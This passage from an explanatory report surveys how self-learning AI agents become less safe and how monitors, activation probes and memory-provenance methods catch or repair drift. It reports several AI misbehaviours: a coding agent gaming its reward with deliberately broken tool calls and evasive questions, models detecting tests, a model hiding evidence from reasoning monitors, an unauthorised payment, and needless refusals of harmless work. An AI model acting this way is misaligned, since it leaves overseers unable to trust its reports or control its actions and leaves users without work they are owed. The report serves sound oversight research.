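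When Mao and colleagues replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents became less safe after harmless tasks alone, because Zhao and colleagues tested harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues ended with harmless ones. Ordinary experience can make an agent more likely to obey a harmful request, but harm in response to harmless requests occurred mostly after harmful tasks.

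Few bad examples were enough. In two combinations, three harmful tasks raised harm in the new session from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%. (The 16.0% before any harmful task is hard to square with the 1.5% average in the other test.)

### New weights

Absolute-Zero trains a model on coding problems that the model sets for itself. Shao and colleagues compared four models before and after this training by measuring the share of safe answers on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and SALAD-Bench, a set of about 21,300.

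| Starting model | HarmBench, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | Malicious code, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The training data contained no explicitly harmful material. When the training was repeated with a test after every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on tasks chosen from its own failures, also became less safe, with its rate of unsafe completions rising from 39.5% to 55.3%. These small models refused less than a third of the malicious-code requests even before this training, so the effect may not be the same size in a commercial model with heavier safety training.

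Some commercial products do learn from live use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its autocomplete model on the suggestions that users accepted or rejected (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). That model handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor then applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that turns billions of tokens of user interaction into rewards, adjusts all the weights and runs the new version through a set of evaluations, of which it names only CursorBench. If the evaluations show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so the model can change several times a day.

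In a live comparison, edits by Cursor's agent, Composer, survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes. Jackson and colleagues also describe two problems with the training. The training process discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid the penalty. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor found through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and changed the reward.

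Fixing a habit learned through weight changes differs from fixing one stored as text. The refund agent's logs showed which exchange had led to its bad habit, and someone could have deleted that memory. Composer's habit was in its weights, so its developers had to work out which feature of the reward had produced it, correct that feature and train again. Someone reviewing a weight change therefore needs a record of which model version took each action, the old weights, and the reward rule in force at the time. For a saved skill, the file and its history may be enough.

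### Repeating a test on held-back tasks

A safety score applies to the agent as it was during the test and may reveal little about how it behaves after further learning. Mao and colleagues found that an agent handled the final tasks safely with an empty library but not with the one it had accumulated. The model was the same in both cases, so the library alone caused the difference. The natural remedy is to keep a fixed set of test tasks separate from the agent's ordinary work and repeat them as it learns.

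Suppose the small firm with the bookkeeping agent sets aside 100 invoices for testing. For each test, it runs a copy of the agent with payments blocked and then discards the copy, because an agent that remembers the test could learn from it. The agent handles 90 invoices correctly on day 1 and 82 on day 30, though some of that drop may be due to chance. The next table gives approximate figures for chance variation when an agent's true success rate is 50%, the rate at which this variation is greatest.

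| Tasks in the set | Usual range of one score (95%) | Difference between two separate scores that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% ± 31 points | 44 points |
| 40 | 50% ± 15 points | 22 points |
| 100 | 50% ± 10 points | 14 points |
| 400 | 50% ± 5 points | 7 points |

At a success rate near 90% the ranges are narrower, but chance could still produce a fall from 90 to 82 between two separate samples. If the firm uses the same invoices both times, it can make a more precise comparison by counting the invoices whose result changed. If eight went from right to wrong and none went the other way, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If 15 got worse and seven got better, the score falls by the same eight points, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. Running the unchanged day-1 agent twice also shows how many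 results change without any learning. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), which evaluates self-evolving agents over long streams of tasks, examines this randomness and the effect of task order.

The same reasoning applies to the mathematics results. The GRPO version of Qwen went from 93 correct answers to 71 on the same 157 questions, which is hard to attribute to chance unless about 80% of the answers switched between correct and incorrect. The untrained version went from 86 to 79, which is weak evidence of a decline if 35 answers switched and fairly strong evidence if only seven did.

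A real fall shows that the agent now does worse on this kind of task, but not why. The cause may lie outside the agent, for example in a supplier's new invoice format or an altered tool. Running the saved day-1 agent again on day 30 would help rule out an outside cause.

A steady score is harder to interpret, because a fixed set can miss a good deal:

- If all the invoices are below the payment limit, the set cannot detect the note that led to the payment to Orme.
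- An unsafe skill affects only the tasks that retrieve it. On the OpenClaw harness, one learning method wrote unsafe skills of very broad scope that none of the final tasks retrieved, so measured harm was zero.
- Payment tasks don't test how the agent treats confidential sources. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a benchmark in which merging memories drops limits on how an agent may use a source.
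- The agent may recognise the test. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview, that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in it.

If a developer released a new version every five hours and tested each one with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would get a false alarm about every four days. Loosening the threshold would reduce these alarms but let small losses through, and 20 successive losses of half a point add up to ten points. A developer can catch this gradual decline by comparing each version with a fixed early version as well as with the one before it.

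### Learning that makes an agent safer

Learning doesn't have to make an agent worse. Jackson and colleagues argue that live use exposes cheating better than a simulation does, because a model that cheats in a simulation earns a higher score, while real users complain when their work doesn't get done. Composer's two tricks partly support this argument, since both made the product less useful and Cursor noticed. The argument is weaker when the user benefits from the fault, as when a customer receives an undeserved refund and gives a high rating.

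Mao and colleagues tested a safeguard that checks each new skill, deletes or narrows the unsafe parts, and retires skills that later lead to harm. With two learning methods on OpenClaw, the safeguard cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of final tasks the agent completed fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A variant that protected useful steps kept completion at 52.0%, with harm at 5.3%.

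The comparison condition used the same machinery but judged skills only by their usefulness. It still cut harm to 8.0% and raised completion to 72.0%, so much of the benefit may come from ordinary pruning of poor skills. The difference between 8.0% and 4.0% is 12 versus 6 harmful tasks out of 150, which could be chance.

When Zhao and colleagues let agents save experiences of refusing harmful tasks, the agents became less likely to carry out such tasks later, even if their memory also held examples of complying. But the agents also began to refuse harmless requests. A held-back test set therefore needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because testing only on harmful requests would show the safety improvement but not the unnecessary refusals.

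Attempts to restore safety have only partly succeeded. Extra safety training raised the smallest Absolute-Zero model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the 64.0% it had before it began to train itself. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%. Operators can at least delete stored strategies and test the agent again.

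## Tests of monitors that read long transcripts

A test on held-out tasks shows how an agent behaves on the day of the test. Between tests, the operator depends on a monitor that reads the agent's record. An agent that works for days writes more than a person can read, so the monitor is usually another model, which can also lose track of a long text. Most of the experiments below measure how reliably a monitor finds a fault that researchers planted.

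### Four designs

A step monitor scores each action separately. The harness holds back a proposed tool call until the monitor has scored it, then runs the call, blocks it or asks a person. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) contrasts this monitor with an assessor who reads the finished log. The monitor has only the agent's current text and the proposed action, while the assessor has the whole run and sometimes information the agent never had.

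A whole-transcript monitor receives the complete record, with instructions on what to look for, and returns one verdict.

A windowed monitor reads the record in pieces and carries evidence from each piece to the next. *MMG2Skill* (2026) uses this method to improve agents' skills, not to raise alarms. According to its instructions, the reading model receives the task, a rolling summary of earlier turns and the full text of the current window. Such a summary can drop facts, as compaction does.

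An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input instead of the transcript's text. Activations are long lists of numbers that each layer of the model's network produces as it processes text. Developers train the probe on activations from examples they have labelled good or bad, and choose a score that triggers an alarm. The probe then runs while the agent's model processes text. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) takes the activations from a separate guard model, which leaves the agent's own model untouched.

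These designs differ in how many tokens the monitor reads. Suppose a run has 100 steps of 500 tokens each. A step monitor reads 50,000 tokens in total, and so does a whole-transcript monitor that waits until the end. A whole-transcript monitor that rereads everything after each step so that it can intervene reads about 2.5 million. A windowed monitor that reads ten steps at a time and carries a 500-token summary between windows reads about 55,000, and its alarms come at most ten steps late.

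Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a task in which nothing is wrong has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks. With 100 checks the chance is over 99%, and the operator would have to cut the rate per check to about 0.05% to keep the chance for the whole run at 5%. Neighbouring steps are seldom independent, so the actual chance of a false alarm during a run would usually be lower. *PASTABench* (2026), a set of 1,139 trajectories, tests how well monitors judge whether to intervene, when, and because of what risk.

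### The suspicion gap

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor that reads the whole transcript can still tell bad runs from good ones as transcripts get longer. They started from an existing benchmark in which an agent reads a user's emails, works out what she owes her friends and pays them. They planted one of four violations: a payment to an address almost identical to the right one, a payment to the wrong person for a named role, a prohibited payment split into smaller ones, or a payment the user had ruled out. Each bad run had a counterpart without the violation.

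Extra email and file searches lengthened the runs, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. The violation came near the beginning, the middle or the end, with 20 runs for each combination of length and position. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families, served as monitors and scored each run from 1 (nothing suspicious) to 5. The main measure was

suspicion gap = mean score of malicious runs − mean score of benign runs

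A perfect monitor would have a gap of 4. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the whole transcript, the gap fell to about zero for transcripts above 50,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues also report that standard monitors gave harmless runs higher scores than malicious ones in contexts longer than 30,000 tokens.

In their remedy, ledger-based monitoring, one model reads the full transcript and writes a short structured record of the relevant facts, and another model scores the run from that record alone. With this method, Sonnet's gap stayed above 1.5 for most types of violation, even in the longest runs.

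To see how this works, suppose a monitor applies it to the bookkeeping agent's month. The extraction model might produce these entries:

| Item | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in force | Ask before paying more than €2,000 | Owner's message, day 6 |
| Payment | €2,600 to Orme | Tool call, day 30 |
| Question to the owner first | None found | All messages on day 30 |
| Exemption for Orme | None found | All the owner's messages |
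| Related note | "Regular suppliers: pay without asking" | Memory store, day 30 |

The judge receives these five lines and is asked whether the agent followed the limit in force. It can answer no without reading a month of invoices, and the note points to a likely cause. But the judge depends entirely on the extraction. If the first model had recorded the original €1,000 limit and missed the change on day 6, the judge would also flag the €1,600 payment to Hallam, and nothing in the ledger would reveal the mistake. Giving a source for each entry at least lets a person check it.

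### What the ledger result supports

The experiment doesn't cleanly separate extracting facts from judging them, because much of the judging took place in the extraction stage. For three of the four violations, the extraction model also had to return "pass" or "fail", and the judge's instructions tied a pass to a score of 1 and a fail to a 4 or 5.

The comparison also gave the ledger an advantage. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each known violation, including one about an instruction to verify the recipient, while the ordinary monitor had to look for anything suspicious. It was also told that actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious. A fairer baseline would have been one model that read the whole transcript with the same specific question. Without that baseline, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the ledger and how much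 from knowing what to look for.

Knowing what to look for does help. The bookkeeping firm can check specifically for payments over its limit, but it would still need a general monitor for faults it hasn't thought of.

The gains also varied by model and by violation. Only detection of payments the user had ruled out improved for all seven models, and the weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex violations. When the violation was a split payment, Haiku 4.5 as an ordinary monitor refused to assess 80% to 100% of the runs, apparently because it interpreted the question as a request to help with money laundering. Neutral wording in the ledger prompt prevented the refusals, but sometimes did not make clear to the judge that the pattern mattered.

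The difference between a monitor's average scores for malicious and harmless runs can also hide poor performance. A monitor that scores harmless runs 2 or 3, equally often, and every malicious run 4 has a difference of 1.5 and separates the two groups perfectly. A monitor that scores three-eighths of malicious runs 5 and every other run 1 has the same difference but misses most malicious runs. Operators need to know what share of malicious runs a monitor catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

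### Carrying the task from step to step

He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, built a monitor that works during the run and keeps its own record of the task. It works as follows:

1. Before the run, a model turns the user's request into a list of things to complete, with the evidence that would show each one complete.
2. At each step, one model call reads the latest action and result alongside the monitor's memory, and fills in fixed fields, such as whether the action fits the agent's role.
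3. Fixed formulas turn the fields into three deviations between 0 and 1, for role, goal and evidence, and combine them into a score u.
4. The monitor adds u to a running total s and raises an alarm if either is too high. Certain patterns in the fields can also trigger one.

The running total follows

s(t) = γ × s(t−1) + u(t)

where γ sets how much of the old total remains. Suppose γ is 0.8, the alarm threshold is 0.9 and every step deviates by 0.2. No single step looks serious, but the total climbs towards 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1 and triggers an alarm at step 11. If every step deviates by only 0.1, the total never exceeds 0.5, however long the run lasts. Setting γ to 1 would remove that ceiling, but then the monitor's own small misreadings would also add up without limit.

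He and colleagues tested the monitor on 248 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, covering desktop tasks, company accounts and clinical records. In 81 of these, the agent started well but then drifted from its task. With GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B interpreting the steps, the monitor's F1 score was above 93% in every domain. F1 combines the share of drifted runs the monitor caught with the share of its alarms that were right. The monitor flagged at most 4.2% of the sound runs in any domain.

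The monitor did much worse on another 87 runs, in which the agent seemed to make progress but left gaps, relied on weak evidence or carried on after finishing. Across three interpreting models and three domains, F1 ranged from 0% to 98.4%, with a median of 18.2%. The best results came from desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows that a job is complete. Careful checking and pointless checking leave similar records when the work consists of reading.

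The experiment's simpler monitors, which judged one step, three steps or the full record, had F1 scores near zero on these harder runs at every length. A more defensive monitor caught many of these runs but also flagged almost every sound run. All of these monitors used default settings designed for general safety, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of carrying state forward. He and colleagues got more convincing evidence by keeping a run the same but swapping in a different task. The monitor's score almost always rose, as it should if the monitor compares the run with its assignment.

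The runs test whether the monitor checks for the right thing, but they averaged only 7.9 steps, so they provide little evidence about its memory over days.

### Longer records and real sessions

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on records of 100 real coding sessions in which a user eventually objected to something the agent had decided. The researchers cut each record off just before the objection and asked the models to find the decision and cite the evidence for it. The records averaged about 54,000 tokens.

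The models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions when reading the original record. For the three models analysed by length, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The comparison used different sessions, not one session at several lengths, so the longer ones may be harder for reasons other than length.

Sun and colleagues then used a program to group each user request with the agent's actions and replies, link every item to its source and mark which requests belonged to the current task. This raised the hit rate for all eight models, by 3 to 12 percentage points, and needed no extra model calls to organise the record. The best result was still 61%. A model could also find the right passage without understanding why the decision mattered.

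*The Oversight Gap* (2026) varied session length more directly, from 2 to 64 turns. Monitors given a single transcript performed at chance at every length, because the researchers had designed the transcripts so that no single one contained evidence of the fault. Monitors given a pair of transcripts and the relevant rule could detect the fault, but two of the seven fell from near perfect in short sessions to barely better than chance in long ones. Their scores on short sessions did not predict this drop, so an operator has to test each monitor at the lengths it will read.

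General tests of long reading show similar results. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), nearly all of 26 models answered questions less accurately with 128,000 tokens of documents than with 32,000, and most gave made-up answers more often. A monitor that makes up answers could report events that never happened.

One defence is to make the monitor show its evidence. *EVIDENT* (2026), which judges agents that operate a screen, has the judge list what is visible before assessing whether the agent succeeded, and doesn't accept the agent's own thoughts as proof. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) stores the full record but gives the judge only pointers to selected evidence and a tool for opening the files behind them. This takes less compute than reading everything, but the judge has to open the right files.

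### Reading activations

In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) showed early on that activations can reveal a change of task. They recorded a model's activations after it read the user's request and again after it read an outside document. They then trained a classifier on the difference to detect documents containing an instruction that didn't come from the user. On six models, the classifier's AUC was above 0.99. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

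Here the change had a clear before and after, which slow drift lacks. The bookkeeping agent's notes changed over weeks, and comparing them with the day 1 notes would also pick up every legitimate instruction from the owner.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) includes long-context tests of probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly harmless code. The table compares some of the probes with Gemini models that read the prompt as text.

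| Monitor | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest single tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% |
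| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% |

Averaging scores across all tokens dilutes the signal. If 100 tokens score 10 and the rest of a million score 0, the average is 0.001. Taking the highest single score finds the signal but also flags almost half of the harmless prompts. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens works much better than either method and avoids training on long prompts, which takes 22 times as many resources.

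That solution suits harm concentrated in one passage, but gradual drift may have no such passage. The test closest to gradual drift used conversations that became harmful over several turns. The ten-token probe missed 26% of these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

Gao's tests of agents show that a monitor with a good AUC can still work poorly as an alarm. One probe predicted whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B would carry out an unwanted instruction it had just read, with an AUC of 0.92. But when Gao set the threshold to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. At a threshold meant to allow 10%, two related monitors produced false alarms in 19% and 20% of cases. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would set off far too many alarms.

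Setting a threshold also takes more data than many tests have. Suppose an operator sets the alarm just above the highest score among m independent sound runs. If the true false-alarm rate were over 5%, the chance that none of those runs scored higher would be below 0.95 to the power m, which falls under 5% only when m reaches 59. By the same formula, a rate of 1% requires 299 sound runs. Another of Gao's tests had only 23, so the monitor set no threshold.

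Gao points out that a model computes its activations from the text it reads, so an ideal reader with the same text would learn nothing more from the activations. But real readers are far from ideal, and real logs are often incomplete. If a transcript omits the model's reasoning, the activations may carry information that an outside monitor lacks, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use them.

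### Relying on written reasoning

Many monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper that, according to Gizmodo, called this signal valuable but "fragile". A year later, OpenAI reported that the signal had weakened.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. A higher figure is worse for monitoring because the model has more control over what its reasoning reveals.

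Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI says that most of its evidence comes from tests with that instruction, that it found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. But *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes the system card, OpenAI's longer technical report, as saying that monitorability was also lower in the company's standard evaluations, which don't include that instruction. The Stack quotes the card as reporting a similar fall at most output lengths when the monitor sees the full context.

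OpenAI also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but the number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. If the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, some of the difference could come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

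Whether monitors can keep relying on models' reasoning also depends on how companies design their models. Reports that Astra uses a looped architecture, in which a model repeats internal processing before it produces text, alarmed several safety experts. According to Fortune (2026), they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the idea further, until models' reasoning became unreadable. OpenAI, which now monitors Astra's full trajectories, concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

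Written reasoning may be more useful against ordinary drift than these results suggest. The bookkeeping agent had nothing to hide, so it might well have written "Orme is a regular supplier, so there is no need to ask." A monitor could have traced that sentence to the faulty note. But an honest account can be incomplete, as Claude Sonnet 4's stated beliefs were in the debate experiments.

### Accuracy, cost and delay

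The results in the next table come from different tasks, so they cannot rank the designs against each other.

| Design | Accuracy in one or two tests | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step monitor | Best AUC of 0.73 on runs whose individual steps all looked normal (He and colleagues) | One short reading per action | Can stop the action |
| Whole transcript | Suspicion gap near 0 above 50,000 tokens (Yang and colleagues) | One long reading, or many if repeated | Usually after the run |
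| Ledger, then judge | Gap above 1.5 for most violations at that length (Yang and colleagues) | One long reading and one short | After the run, unless repeated |
| State carried between steps | F1 above 93% for drift with the two larger models; median of 18% for empty progress (He and colleagues) | About one model call per step | About one step |
| Activation probe | Missed 3% of attacks in long prompts (Kramár and colleagues); caught none of 38 unsafe agent cases at a strict threshold (Gao) | Less than a ten-thousandth of a model monitor | While the model reads |

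Combining designs makes sense because their costs differ so much. Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap. A small firm could similarly have a simple program check every payment against the limit and a model read the full record once a day. The program could stop the payment to Orme, and the daily reading might find the note before any large invoice arrived.

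### Staged faults and ordinary drift

Staged tests need known answers, so researchers usually plant a distinct fault. Ordinary drift is often a series of reasonable steps from a wrong assumption, taken without malicious intent. The general monitor in Yang and colleagues' experiment looked for deception, hidden agendas and sabotage, so it could correctly find none of these in the bookkeeping agent and still miss the unauthorised payment. The ledger's narrower question, whether the agent followed an instruction, suits drift better because the answer doesn't depend on motive.

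The share of bad runs also differs between tests and deployment. Suppose a monitor catches 72% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, which is about what one of Gao's monitors was set to achieve when predicting whether a model would refuse a request. If half of the runs are bad, as in a test built from matched pairs, about 93% of the runs it flags are bad. If one run in a hundred is bad, only about 13% of the flagged runs are. *ATBench* (2026), a collection of 1,000 trajectories for testing monitors, explicitly doesn't estimate how often deployed agents behave unsafely, so an operator cannot take that rate from the benchmark.

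The real sessions that Sun and colleagues used are closer to ordinary use. But their labels depend on users' objections, and users can object only to what they notice. The test therefore omits decisions that nobody noticed, which an operator would most want a monitor to find.

Even careful labelling leaves doubt about what counts as drift. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) looked for cases in which an agent had the current facts in its context but acted on an old or incomplete version of them. Two passes by a model judge agreed at 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge from another model family agreed with the first at only 0.37, and where human reviewers differed from the judge, they found less drift. If judges disagree this much, a monitor's score depends partly on whose labels the test used.

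An operator could make a more realistic test from its own records by changing the authorisation and keeping the behaviour the same. The bookkeeping firm could make two copies of the day-30 record and add to one a message from the owner that exempts Orme from the limit. Both copies would show the same payment, but a good monitor should flag only the copy without the message.

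## Tests of methods that record an agent's state explicitly

A monitor can tell those two copies apart only because one of them contains the owner's message. In working logs, such messages are often missing or appear far from the actions they justify. The harness can record an agent's state as it changes, in a form that people and other programs can check, so that monitors don't have to reconstruct it. Most of the methods below keep such a record as the agent works, but a ledger-based monitor extracts one from the transcript afterwards.

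### Provenance, versions, checks and rollback

The provenance of the bookkeeping agent's note "Hallam approved, no need to ask" would include the owner's reply on day 4, the invoice it concerned, and the fact that the agent chose the wording. Versioning keeps the old text whenever an item changes, so a reader can see what the notes contained on any day. A check before writing compares a proposed note with its source or with rules the agent is not allowed to change. Rollback restores an earlier version of memory and, if done thoroughly, also removes whatever the agent derived from the bad item.

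Rollback requires old versions to return to and provenance records to find derived items. Ding and colleagues found that 153 of the 435 works in their survey address provenance, but mostly as a fixed log for accountability. Few keep links that a program can follow when deleting or undoing something.

### Repairing a false note, a summary and a payment

If the bookkeeping agent's harness had stored such links, an investigator on day 30 could have followed them from the €2,600 payment to Orme back to the Hallam note, then forward from the note to everything else it affected.

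| Item | What its links lead to | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Note: "Hallam approved, no need to ask" | The owner's reply about one €1,240 invoice | Replace it with "Owner approved one €1,240 invoice from Hallam" |
| Merged note: "Regular suppliers: pay without asking" | The Hallam note and several similar ones | Withdraw it, check the other notes, and write a new summary from the corrected ones |
| Payment of €2,600 to Orme | The merged note and the month-end procedure | Tell the owner, and ask Orme for the money back if she objects |

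The month-end procedure needs the same repair as the merged note. The links also lead to the €1,600 payment to Hallam on day 10, but a good repair must leave that payment unchanged because the owner had already raised the limit to €2,000.

The firm cannot undo the payment by restoring the agent's memory from day 29, and the restarted agent may pay Orme twice. Ding and colleagues describe research in which restored agents wrote requests that differed slightly from the originals, and outside systems treated them as new. The harness therefore has to keep a record of completed payments that survives the rollback.

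Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, automated this kind of repair:

1. The harness records links between memories, claims, plans, tool calls and answers as the agent works.
2. Once someone has identified a false memory, a program follows the links to everything that may depend on it. Coming later in the log doesn't make an item suspect.
3. The program keeps any item that also has support from a source outside the suspect group.
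4. It deletes the false memory, hides unsupported derived memories from the agent, and marks the affected reasoning as invalid.
5. The agent reruns only the steps needed for a new answer.

In 150 constructed cases from shopping, travel and customer support, the memory-repair method produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time. The best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair, was correct 77.3% of the time and needed more model calls. But when agents kept using the repaired memory, the failure returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. In 50 harder cases adapted from longer records, the method recovered 68.0%, compared with 54.0% for the next best method, and 5.9% of failures returned.

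The bookkeeping example suggests one way a failure could return. The program hides an unsupported memory only if that memory repeats a number, identifier, date or status term that appears in the false memory but in no sound one. "Regular suppliers: pay without asking" contains none of these, so it would stay active. It might also pass the test for independent support, because one acceptable source is enough and nobody has yet identified the other merged notes as false.

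*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter order, first withdrawing everything derived from the bad source and then restoring only the items that pass validation. This reduced agents' exposure to invalid memories from between 69.8% and 94.3% to zero. It also restored over 90% of the valid items that a full repair would have restored, at 57% to 76% of the cost. The reduction to zero depends on knowing every provenance link, and is almost guaranteed when all of them are known. For the bookkeeping firm, withdrawing first would mean more questions to the owner during the repair, but that is less harmful than another unauthorised payment.

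### Repairing notes or rereading the sources

An agent can avoid much of this by keeping no derived notes and rereading its sources each time. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared rereading with keeping notes, using records from intensive care units. Two small language models compiled lists of patients' medications after a document was withdrawn or replaced.

None of the methods listed a withdrawn drug in 288 uses, which is expected because they all removed the withdrawn document and everything derived from it. Repairing only the affected notes took a tenth to a fifth as many tokens as rebuilding all of them. But when Chu also counted the tokens for creating and using the notes, repair took 3.5 to 4.3 times as many as rereading the full record.

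Notes became more competitive with full rereading as records got longer. At about 10,000 tokens, notes became cheaper after 2 to 14 uses, partly because the models cut their note-taking short. Rereading only the sources permitted for the task was cheapest at every length tested.

These records were much shorter than the history of an agent that has worked for months, which may be too long to reread in full. But the bookkeeping agent's owner sent only a few messages about payment limits. The agent could quickly reread them before each large payment and wouldn't need a merged note.

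### SSGM, a design that nobody has tested

Lam and colleagues propose Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), a framework that puts a layer of checks between the agent and its memory store. When the agent proposes a new memory, the layer rejects it if it contradicts a set of protected core facts. When the agent retrieves memories, the layer removes any that the current user may not see or that have gone too long without use. The store has two parts, a working memory that can change and a permanent log of raw observations. The system periodically uses the log to correct the working memory.

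The framework scores a memory's freshness as

w = exp(−(Δτ / η)^κ)

where Δτ is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the memory, η sets how fast memories fade and κ sets the shape of the curve. Suppose η is 30 days, κ is 1 and the agent ignores memories that score below 0.5. A memory then drops out after about 21 days without use. The owner's €2,000 limit could easily go unused for that long if the agent retrieves it only for large invoices, while the false note about regular suppliers would stay fresh because the agent uses it every day. Standing rules would need an exemption, which the retrieval formula lacks.

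Lam and colleagues also give a bound on drift. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T updates is at most T × ε. Correcting the memory every N updates lowers this bound to about N × ε, plus any error the correction leaves behind. With 1,000 updates and a correction every 50, the bound is 20 times lower, not counting that leftover error. The theorem assumes that the correction works, but a language model doing the correcting could misread the log, just as the bookkeeping agent misread the owner's reply.

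SSGM is only a proposal, and Lam and colleagues suggest three hypotheses for others to test: the checks limit drift, permission filters reduce leaks between users, and checking for contradictions slows down memory writing. They acknowledge that strict checks could block legitimate changes, such as a user's new address. Like constraint pinning, SSGM therefore needs a trusted way to replace a rule.

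### Springdrift, one agent over 23 days

Brady (2026) built and ran *Springdrift*, a system with a permanent log. Springdrift keeps ten stores for things like events, facts, tasks and emails. In normal operation it only adds entries to them, and it works out the current state by replaying the entries in order. Another log records every model call, tool call and safety decision, with a link to the step that started it. Git, a program for tracking versions of files, keeps regular copies of everything.

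One copy of the agent worked for one operator over 23 days, 19 of them active, and produced 24,035 entries in this log. As a demonstration, Brady reconstructed a single 56-second step from the files alone, including its six model calls and five tool calls. In that step, the agent was diagnosing a fault in its own record-keeping. (The paper dates this diagnosis to 15 March in one place and 28 March in another.)

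Another episode shows that a detailed log can still mislead if it mislabels the source of a message. Springdrift's sub-agents had a tool for asking the operator questions, but its messages reached the main agent as if the operator had typed them. The main agent noticed odd patterns in its conversations and traced them to the tool, which Brady then replaced. Until then, an auditor would have found these messages recorded as ordinary user input.

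A single system can show that such a record is feasible and that a person can use it to reconstruct at least one decision, but not how often an investigation would succeed or whether the record improved the agent's work. Brady chose five episodes to illustrate the design, didn't run the agent with parts of the system removed, and doesn't claim that the system is effective in general.

### What memory software leaves out

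Ding and colleagues designed the Always-On Evaluation Protocol (AOEP-v0) to test whether memory software keeps the information needed to govern an agent. The protocol feeds a series of events to a memory system, queries it with neutral questions, and builds a snapshot of its state from the answers. It checks whether the system gives the right final value, as an ordinary memory test would, but also whether, for example, a deleted value survives somewhere or an action relied on a lapsed permission.

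Each event carries information that a plain note lacks:

- a key that identifies the operation, so that a write repeated after a restart counts only once
- links to the events it follows from, replaces or conflicts with
- a permission epoch, which is a number that goes up whenever someone changes what the agent may do
- the source and how far to trust it
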